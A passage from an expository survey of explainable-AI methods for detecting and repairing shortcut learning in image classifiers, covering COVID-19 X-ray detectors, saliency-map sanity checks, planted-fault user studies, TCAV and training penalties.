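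A foundation model has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity. The model turns picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi_1(x), \Phi_2(x), \dots$, and the similarity of two pictures is

$$\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

The method applies relevance propagation to each number in both lists and multiplies the results. This gives a score to every pair of patches, one from each picture. The similarity that a medical model found between two chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from text added to both images.

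A classifier built on that model was right for 88.6% of test images, counting ill and healthy patients equally. All its false alarms came from one of the two data sources, which supplied 25 of the 70 healthy images. The classifier labeled 40% of those 25, about ten, as ill. It labeled the other 45 correctly, which lowered the overall false-alarm rate to 14%. Developers could have found the weak group by scoring each source separately, but only if they had kept a record of where the images came from, which the similarity heatmaps did not require.

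Kauffmann and colleagues also tested general-purpose models. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The logos made almost no difference for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn from images alone. But these two had trouble classifying fish, because the similarities they found between pictures depended on the people in them. Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% when the test included only pictures with people.

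The researchers conclude that such cues come less from the data than from the way the models learn. For instance, CLIP's training rewards reading text because it helps the model match pictures with captions. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the learning method, since CLIP was also trained on different data.

Their most surprising example is a program that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph differs from photographs of sound products. It missed 4% of defects at first and 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. Heatmaps had shown that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. The new method smoothed this detail away, so fewer defective products differed enough to be flagged. A team making this change after release would have expected better results.

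### Searching the parts of a network

All these methods trace outputs back to pixels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) start instead with the network's parts and try to describe each one. This helps because a heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are.

For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most strongly, about 30 in the main experiments, and crops them to the part responsible. It passes the crops to a second, CLIP-style model, which places pictures and phrases in a common space so that a picture of a palm tree is close to the words "palm tree". The neuron's position in this space is the average of its crops' positions. A developer can then type a word such as "watermark" and retrieve the nearest neurons. A form of relevance propagation measures how much each neuron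 contributes to a given class.

A developer has to suspect watermarks before searching for them. But SemanticLens also lists neurons that matter to a class and match none of the expected descriptions. Dreyer and colleagues examined these neurons for the class "ox" in a network trained on ImageNet and found that three responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the ox pictures.

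To measure the effect, they generated pictures that contained some of these things but no ox. When a picture contained only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the network almost always gave it a lower ox score than a picture of a real ox (AUC above 0.98). When all three appeared together, the network still usually scored a real ox higher, but the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among its top five answers for more than half of the pictures. A developer who tested one cue at a time would have missed most of this effect.

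Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 more classes, and in every one the network relied partly on something other than the object, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. That alone does not show that the network would fail on a shovel without snow. The result also depends on which descriptions the researchers listed as valid. In an older network, many neurons responded to several unrelated things, so no single description fitted them.

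The second model limits how accurate the descriptions can be. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP gives undue weight to text and logos, and a related model may do the same. If several crops contain lettering, that model could place a neuron near "watermark" even though the neuron responds to something else in the crops. Developers can guard against this by looking at the crops and, as with the horse tag, editing the suspected cue out of a picture to see whether the output changes.

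## COVID-19 chest X-rays: detectors that failed at other hospitals

In 2020, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained detectors in the same way and found that they did much worse on scans from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They then used explanations to find out what the detectors had learned. The figures below come from their preprint; the journal version appeared in 2021.

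### Positive and negative scans from different places

Few scans of COVID-19 patients existed when these groups began. Developers typically took them from one collection and scans of people without the disease from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same for their first data set. The negative scans were 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The positive ones came from a collection of 408 images that researchers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and websites.

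Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as lettering style or cropping, therefore predicted the diagnosis. A network that learned nothing about lungs and only recognised which collection a scan came from would still have an AUC of about 1 on held-out scans. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding.

They intended their second data set to be fairer. All its scans came from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team had published both the positive and the negative scans. But the 96,270 negative scans came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positive scans came from several hospitals and a different period.

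Networks with equal test scores can behave differently on other data, so DeGrave and colleagues trained a widely used type of network several times on each data set and averaged the results.

| Training data | AUC, held-out scans from the same sources | AUC, scans from the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first detector lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Taking all the scans from one region did not prevent these losses.

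The Valencia data contain at least one easy cue, the direction of the X-rays. They passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the scans in the positive collection, compared with 4.7% in the negative collection. A program that labelled every front-to-back scan as COVID-19 would have an AUC of about 0.77 on these data. On the first data set its AUC would be about 0.43, worse than guessing, because front-to-back scans are more common there in the negative collection (40%) than in the positive one (26%).

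DeGrave and colleagues also considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an existing network, did not narrow the gap. Scans from scientific papers might show the disease more clearly than ordinary hospital scans, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish scans, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation. However, the scores on outside scans don't identify the shortcuts or rule out that a detector uses the lungs and fails because another hospital's equipment makes them look different.

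### Heatmaps and altered scans

DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps compare each scan with COVID-negative scans from the training data and mark the pixels that account for the difference in output. In some scans, they marked the lungs, where the disease is visible. They also often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and arrows that appeared only in the images collected from scientific papers. Other marked regions included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. The researchers suspected that these regions reflected how each hospital positioned its patients and from which side it took the X-ray.

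To see what would have to change in these regions, the researchers also made counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a scan that should get the opposite diagnosis. They used a CycleGAN, in which two generators learn together. Generator $G$ turns a negative scan into one that looks positive, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell generated scans from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce convincing results. The generators must also be able to undo each other's changes, so training penalises

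$$\mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x))-x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y))-y\|_1,$$

where $x$ is a negative scan, $y$ is a positive one and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Without this penalty, $G$ could replace every scan with an unrelated positive one.

The generators made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. But they also often added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness along the image borders.

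These generators learned from the collections of scans, not from the detectors, so their changes show only what a detector could use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered scans to their detectors, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The researchers inferred that the generators had altered most of the features the detectors relied on. The test doesn't quite support this, because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, and the change in the lungs alone might have been enough to switch the class.

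### Swapping the markers

To test the effect of the side markers alone, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative scan. The output for the negative scan rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, which raised its predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%, although nothing in the lungs had changed. The output for the positive scan fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a chance of about 99%.

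Pasting anything into a scan might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to their reported p-values, none lowered the positive scan's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative scan's output more than the marker did.

The researchers tested patient position in a similar way. In positive scans, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the image. When they moved a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners, the output rose by about 6.5, again more than it did with all but four of 1,000 random patches. The predicted chance of COVID-19 was still below 1%, so shoulder position was probably one cue among several.

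These edits are good evidence that the detectors responded to markers and shoulders, but they don't show how much of the AUC of 0.992 depended on each cue. A developer could measure that by making the same edit to every test scan and seeing how far the AUC falls.

### What outside data and explanations each miss

Developers can use data from other hospitals to estimate how badly a model will perform elsewhere, which they can't do with a heatmap. Explanations suggest why a model might fail, and developers can compute them even when no outside data exist, as may happen with a new disease.

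An outside test can also overstate a model's ability to detect disease. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative scans in both of DeGrave and colleagues' data sets, so a detector that relied on it in one would keep some of its accuracy when tested on the other. The researchers also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, which had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on outside scans. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a cue at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared on outside scans and shared cues may explain part of the rest, but they did not measure the share directly.

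Some shortcuts exist in nearly every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that detectors of collapsed lungs did worse on two large data sets when the researchers excluded scans with drains. If 60% of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain and nobody else does, a detector that responds only to drains has an AUC of 0.80, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at any other hospital with the same practice. But it is useless for patients who still need a diagnosis, because they don't have a drain yet. If heatmaps kept marking the drains, developers would have a reason to score the detector separately on patients without them.

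Heatmaps can also highlight plausible areas when the data are biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a detector by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps marked areas that radiologists also considered important. Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias in the data when they compared results on internal and external scans. A detector may use the lung region but respond to its contrast, which can differ between sources for reasons unrelated to disease.

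Developers can look for shortcuts in the data before they train a detector. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged the scans in each collection, the average images showed the differences in markers and borders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more systematic check, which uses networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate positive from negative scans, the data contain a sharpness shortcut. COVIDx, an early public data set, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three data sets curated by medical professionals had neither. This check covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of, and it examines the data rather than a particular model.

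DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. Their results are a good reason to require explanations in addition to external tests, but not in place of them.

### Generated photographs and physicians

In a later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tied the generated images directly to the classifier by using a generative model that alters a photograph so that the classifier changes its prediction. Physicians then compare the two versions and describe the differences in medical terms. The researchers made thousands of such pairs, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the Allen School, the computer science school where DeGrave was a student. Differences that recur across many pairs show how the classifier behaves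 overall.

They audited five classifiers of skin lesions, including two phone apps that anyone could download. The classifiers relied partly on pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do. They also relied on previously unreported features, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it may fail at another clinic. Developers would need a physician's help to judge skin texture, since it could be an accident of the data or a sign of sun damage, which is a real risk factor for skin cancer.

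Stanford HAI, the AI institute at one of the universities involved, suggests the approach could extend to radiology and pathology. *RoentMod* (2025) uses edited chest X-rays to look for shortcuts.

The generator can also introduce errors. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be difficult to tell whether an altered image reflects the classifier, the generator's biases or the search procedure. For example, if dark lesions in the generator's training photographs usually have a reddish tint, the generator might add the tint whenever it darkens a lesion. Physicians would then list both changes even if the tint had no effect on the classifier. The paper proposes to build the altered image from the classifier's own explanation, without a generator. The result need not look realistic, because an audit needs a small change that is enough to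 make the classifier assign the other class. Developers who use generated images can reduce the problem by making each suspected change separately, as in the marker test.

### Attri-Net

All these explanations are separate from the classifier and may misdescribe it. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, designed a classifier that has to base its prediction on the explanation. It checks a chest X-ray for several findings, such as an enlarged heart, and handles each one in three steps:

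1. A generator works out how to change the scan $x$ so that it looks like a real scan without finding $c$. The changes form a map $M_c(x)$, and the altered scan is $x + M_c(x)$. A scan with an enlarged heart should need large changes and a scan with a normal heart very small ones.
2. The program averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. For the 320-by-320 scans in the experiments, this leaves a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with values $m_{ij}$.
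3. A logistic regression gives each cell a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}m_{ij}$, which it converts into the probability of the finding.

During training, the program also learns an average map for scans with the finding and another for scans without it. These two maps and the grid of weights are the global explanation, so a developer has three pictures to look at for each finding.

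Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net with ResNet50, a standard opaque network, on three data sets. They also trained a guided version of Attri-Net, which they penalised for changing parts of a scan outside the regions where experts had marked disease. The experts had usually marked those regions on other patients' scans.

| Data set | AUC, ResNet50 | AUC, Attri-Net | AUC, guided Attri-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
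| CheXpert | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.773 |

The unguided version of Attri-Net did about as well as the standard network or slightly better. Both were well below the best published result on CheXpert, 0.930, and another interpretable network reached 0.836 on VinDr-CXR. The comparison suggests that Attri-Net can be as accurate as a standard network, but not that it matches the best available model.

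To test the global explanation, Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert scans with an enlarged heart and trained Attri-Net on the altered data. The text was clearly legible in the average map for enlarged hearts, where the strongest 10% of pixels covered 74.7% of it. It was also faintly visible in the map for fluid in the lungs, perhaps because the two conditions often occur together. When they retrained the model with guidance to ignore that part of the image, that coverage fell to 0.2%.

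This test favoured the method, because the researchers knew what to look for and the text stayed in one place. A side marker whose position varied from scan to scan could blur in the average. Sun and colleagues note that the method may suit chest X-rays particularly well because the organs are always in roughly the same position.

On real, unaltered scans, only 21% of the evidence in the unguided model's maps on CheXpert and 16% on ChestX-ray8 fell inside the areas that experts had marked as diseased. Guidance raised these shares to 40% and 33%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model gains some of its accuracy from features unrelated to the disease.

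Developers can read the last step of Attri-Net completely, but the generator that draws the maps is an opaque neural network. They can see that it changed the heart but not why. In principle, it could respond to a marker in the corner of the scan by drawing larger changes over the heart, and the map would still look medically sensible. Developers could test for this by swapping the markers of two scans and checking whether the maps change over the hearts.

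## Planted faults: whether explanations reveal an unknown error

Sun and colleagues could measure how clearly Attri-Net's maps showed a shortcut because they had added the text to the scans themselves. With a real shortcut, nobody knows in advance what the model relies on, so nobody can count the faults that an explanation fails to reveal. Researchers therefore plant faults by damaging a model or its training data in a known way. They then compute an explanation and check whether a person or program can detect the damage from it.

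### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

The crudest way to plant a fault is to destroy what a network has learned. That knowledge is stored in the weights, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when the weights do. The simplest heatmaps come from sensitivity analysis and show the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so changing the weights changes the heatmap.

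In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) substituted random numbers for the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They worked in 17 stages from the layers nearest the output back towards the input, comparing the new heatmap with the original at each stage.

Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. A developer looking at its map for a photograph of a bird would have seen a clear bird with either the trained or the random weights.

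Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies the total by the pixel values. The bird's outline survived several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores did not, so the maps differed in which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. The outline survives because of the multiplication. For example, if four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and random gradients of 0.5, −0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, the products are 0, 0, −0.54 and 0.7. The two bright pixels stand out even though the gradients are random.

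In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily accept this as a reasonable explanation.

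Some of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. A pixel's gradient depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the weights are.

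### What a failed check proves

If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and a random one, developers cannot use it to find out what went wrong in training. The map may still carry some information, because a network's architecture affects its output before any training. If the heatmaps differ, that doesn't prove they explain either network. A program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would also produce a different map for every network, without explaining any of them.

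*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the images used in the check. A photograph of one object is a poor test, since a good explanation and an edge detector would both mark the object. The paper instead used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and the paper concludes that this check gives no reason to prefer either.

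*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods. Every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, but the outcome depended on how the researchers generated the weights.

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind the horse heatmaps, also fail. In 2020, Adebayo and other colleagues found that several methods that favour positive contributions as they work backwards through a network, including one of these versions, hardly responded to changes in its upper layers. This does not undermine Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the source tag, because they also edited the tag out of a photograph. A developer who has only the heatmaps should check whether the version that produced them passes.

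Designers of new methods now run the check themselves. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its heatmaps for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, became less like the originals as more of the network's layers were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps from before and after randomization for its own vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. These results rule out the worst failure on two networks, but they don't show that anyone could use the maps to find a fault.

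### Asking people to judge faulty models

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heatmaps reveal four kinds of fault: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data.

For the background fault, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly when they had no animal in them. Heatmaps from 15 methods marked the backgrounds. The researchers compared these heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

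The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. After the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture was nearly the same as the one from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This makes sense because a heatmap shows which parts of the picture the network relied on, and the animal is in the same place whichever label the picture has.

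Unfamiliar inputs were also hard to spot. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on animals or on general photographs. The gradient maps looked moderately similar to those of a network trained on clothing, but their pixel rankings were unrelated.

The researchers then recruited 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, through a university mailing list. Each acted as a quality tester for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

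Participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, but mostly because its answers were wrong. A model that had learned to recognise each breed by its background is a better test of the heatmaps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and so its answers were presumably mostly right.

| Heatmap | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
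| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. This slightly overstates the failure for the first two methods, since the typical participant rated the background model low, though some still recommended it. The conclusion fits the results for integrated gradients, where the average rating was slightly higher for the background model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81). Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the models without them.

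### Faults that nobody suspects

In that study, the fault was visible in every photograph the participants saw. A developer checking a new model may not have such pictures, or may not know what to look for in them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

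They planted three cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue went with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every child in the "pre-puberty" group. To confirm that a model had learned a cue, they added it to new pictures. If $c(x)$ is picture $x$ with the cue added and $j$ is the class that goes with it, the model's score is

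$$P\big(f(c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the chance that adding the cue switches the answer to that class. Models above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as sound.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it, heatmaps of the faulty model's output marked the tag. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For the blur, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Blur changes the quality of a large area without adding an object that a heatmap could mark.

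The heatmaps also produced false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, heatmaps for the model without the planted fault had similarity scores of 0.46–0.61 with the same tag-only map, although that model ignored the tag.

To represent an unknown fault, the researchers used X-rays without the tag and compared the heatmaps of the faulty and sound models. For guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.75, so its maps showed little sign of the fault. For the other three methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' maps did differ, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal the fault either. The difference would probably not help a developer, who has no sound model for comparison and would not know whether two sound models differ just as much.

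The stronger evidence comes from a study in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for named concepts, or the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
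|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influential pictures lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model.

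Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might have done better. But the data scientists in Kaur's study, who were specialists, missed most of the planted data faults.

Whether a developer finds an unknown cue depends largely on how common it is. Researchers found the source tag in the horse photographs without having planted it, which seems to contradict the results above, but about a fifth of those pictures had a tag. Someone who opens ten of their heatmaps at random therefore has a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% of pictures had a tag, the chance would be about 10%, and the developer would have to open 230 heatmaps to raise it to 90%. The 2022 comparison of heatmaps is the extreme case, since none of its pictures contains the cue.

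A program can inspect more pictures than a person can, but it can also miss the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that cuts pictures into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They did not test SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown.

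### Concept activation vectors

The concept scores in the 2022 study came from a method called TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It measures how much a class depends on a concept that the developer chooses, such as how much "zebra" depends on stripes:

1. The developer collects pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 of them, and a set of random pictures.
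2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the units in one layer produce.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For each zebra picture, it calculates whether the zebra output would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

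If $h$ is the zebra output as a function of the activations $a(x)$, the sensitivity in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

Suppose the layer has two units and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For a picture where the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so more "stripiness" would raise the zebra output. For a picture where the gradient is (1, −2), the sensitivity is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so more stripiness would lower it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. It is a global explanation of the class, but it uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one.

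Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Developers can also check a direction by sorting other pictures along it. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pictures of pinstripes ranked highest.

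In widely used networks, the method found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. It also found that Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds, so a developer might test the network on a sled with no dogs.

The developer has to think of huskies first, because the program needs example pictures to learn a direction. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues scored the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the faulty models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from a sound model's. The fault appeared only when the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, and even then the method struggled with blur. SemanticLens depends less on the developer's guesses, because it can list important neurons that match none of the expected descriptions.

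### Generating pictures from the network

Feature synthesis requires neither a named concept nor pictures that contain the fault. A program starts from a random picture, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen output, adjusts the pixels to raise that output, and repeats. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[h_k(x) - \lambda\rho(x)],$$

where $h_k$ is the output for class $k$ and $\rho$ penalises pictures that are hard to read, such as ones full of fine noise. If a network has learned that forks indicate cicadas, the picture generated for "cicada" might contain something like a fork.

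Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could recognise such clues. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong answer. The triggers were small images pasted into a photograph, textures applied to the whole photograph, or ordinary objects such as a fork.

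The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a pasted trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. They compared each heatmap with the trigger's true position and used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and measures the change in output, consistently beat this baseline.

They then generated pictures with nine synthesis methods, two of them new, and surveyed 1,000 people. A different group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and one more group saw the pictures from all nine. For every trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did clearly better than that with the best methods, but no method helped them choose correctly more than half the time. No method worked for the textures. Pictures generated for individual units inside the network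 were less useful than those generated for the affected class. The group that saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would work for an unsuspected fault. Participants chose from a list that included the right answer, and the researchers knew which class each trigger affected. A developer who didn't know the class might have to look at ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes, with no list of options. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, which makes them easier to find than real faults. However, a developer could test a guess by adding a fork to some photographs, which the participants could not do.

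One of the new methods also found faults that nobody had planted. It generates patches that push the network towards a wrong answer, searches a large collection for real photographs that produce similar activations, and tests those photographs by pasting them into other pictures. In an ordinary network, it found that adding a picture of a cat could cause an envelope to be classified as a carton, and that adding young children could cause a tandem bicycle to be classified as a tricycle. A person still has to work out what the successful photographs have in common. The method was much less successful for unrelated classes. In tests with clothing and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 photographs caused the intended error in at least half of the pictures.

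### From planted faults to real ones

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from planted faults might not transfer to real use. A planted tag usually predicts one class almost perfectly, whereas the COVID-19 detectors seem to have combined several weaker cues, such as side markers and shoulder position. Planted faults are more convincing for comparing methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a model with a known false cue to check its own tests of faithfulness, and both the check and the tests favoured a smoothed version of integrated gradients over the original.

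The studies with people all used mid-2010s convolutional architectures, so their detection rates may not hold for vision transformers. However, TCAV would require users to name a concept before testing it with any network.

A team that tests its own reviewers with planted faults should also show them copies of the model without planted faults, and not say which are which. Otherwise, reviewers who reject every model would appear to have found every fault.

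## Repairing a model after a wrong pattern is found

Developers of the pneumonia model could redraw the asthma curve by hand. A neural network has no such curve, so its developers have to change its training, its activations or its data. Whether the repair appears to help depends on how they test it. In the scanner example, a perfect repair would turn model B, which responds to the mark, into model A, which responds to the tissue. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 90% on test scans from the same hospital and rise from 50% to 90% at the next hospital, so a developer who tested only on scans from the same hospital would reject the repair.

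Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) subtracts it from average accuracy to get the accuracy gap, and treats a high worst-group accuracy with a small gap as a sign that a classifier is robust. On the original test scans, model B is wrong whenever the mark and the diagnosis don't match, so its gap is 95 points, while model A's is about zero.

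Language models show the same conflict between scores. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) compares repairs for models trained on texts with a strong shortcut. On test texts where the shortcut still held, methods not designed to remove it scored highest. But a repair that damages the model also lowers its score on such a test, so a lower score doesn't prove that the repair worked. Developers need at least one test in which the shortcut is absent or misleading.

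### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained networks to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 showed infected leaves, and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. The researchers also made ordinary colour images from three of the bands.

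The researchers put all the images of each disc together in either the training data or the test data, so the networks could not succeed by memorising individual leaves. The hyperspectral network still reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. (Balanced accuracy counts both classes equally, so guessing scores 50%.) The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task, so they made heatmaps and sorted them into groups, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horse photographs. For healthy leaves, the network relied on large areas of the tissue. For infected leaves, it relied on the agar, even when spots were visible. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so it was an excellent cue in this experiment, but it would be useless for plants in a field.

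A plant biologist reviewed the heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. This rule covered every image, so nobody had to correct the heatmaps one by one. For each image, the researchers made a mask that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the networks from the same starting values, with a penalty for using the marked area.

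### A penalty on the wrong reasons

The penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their training procedure minimises

$$L=\sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

- The first term is the prediction error. For image $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The error is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability.
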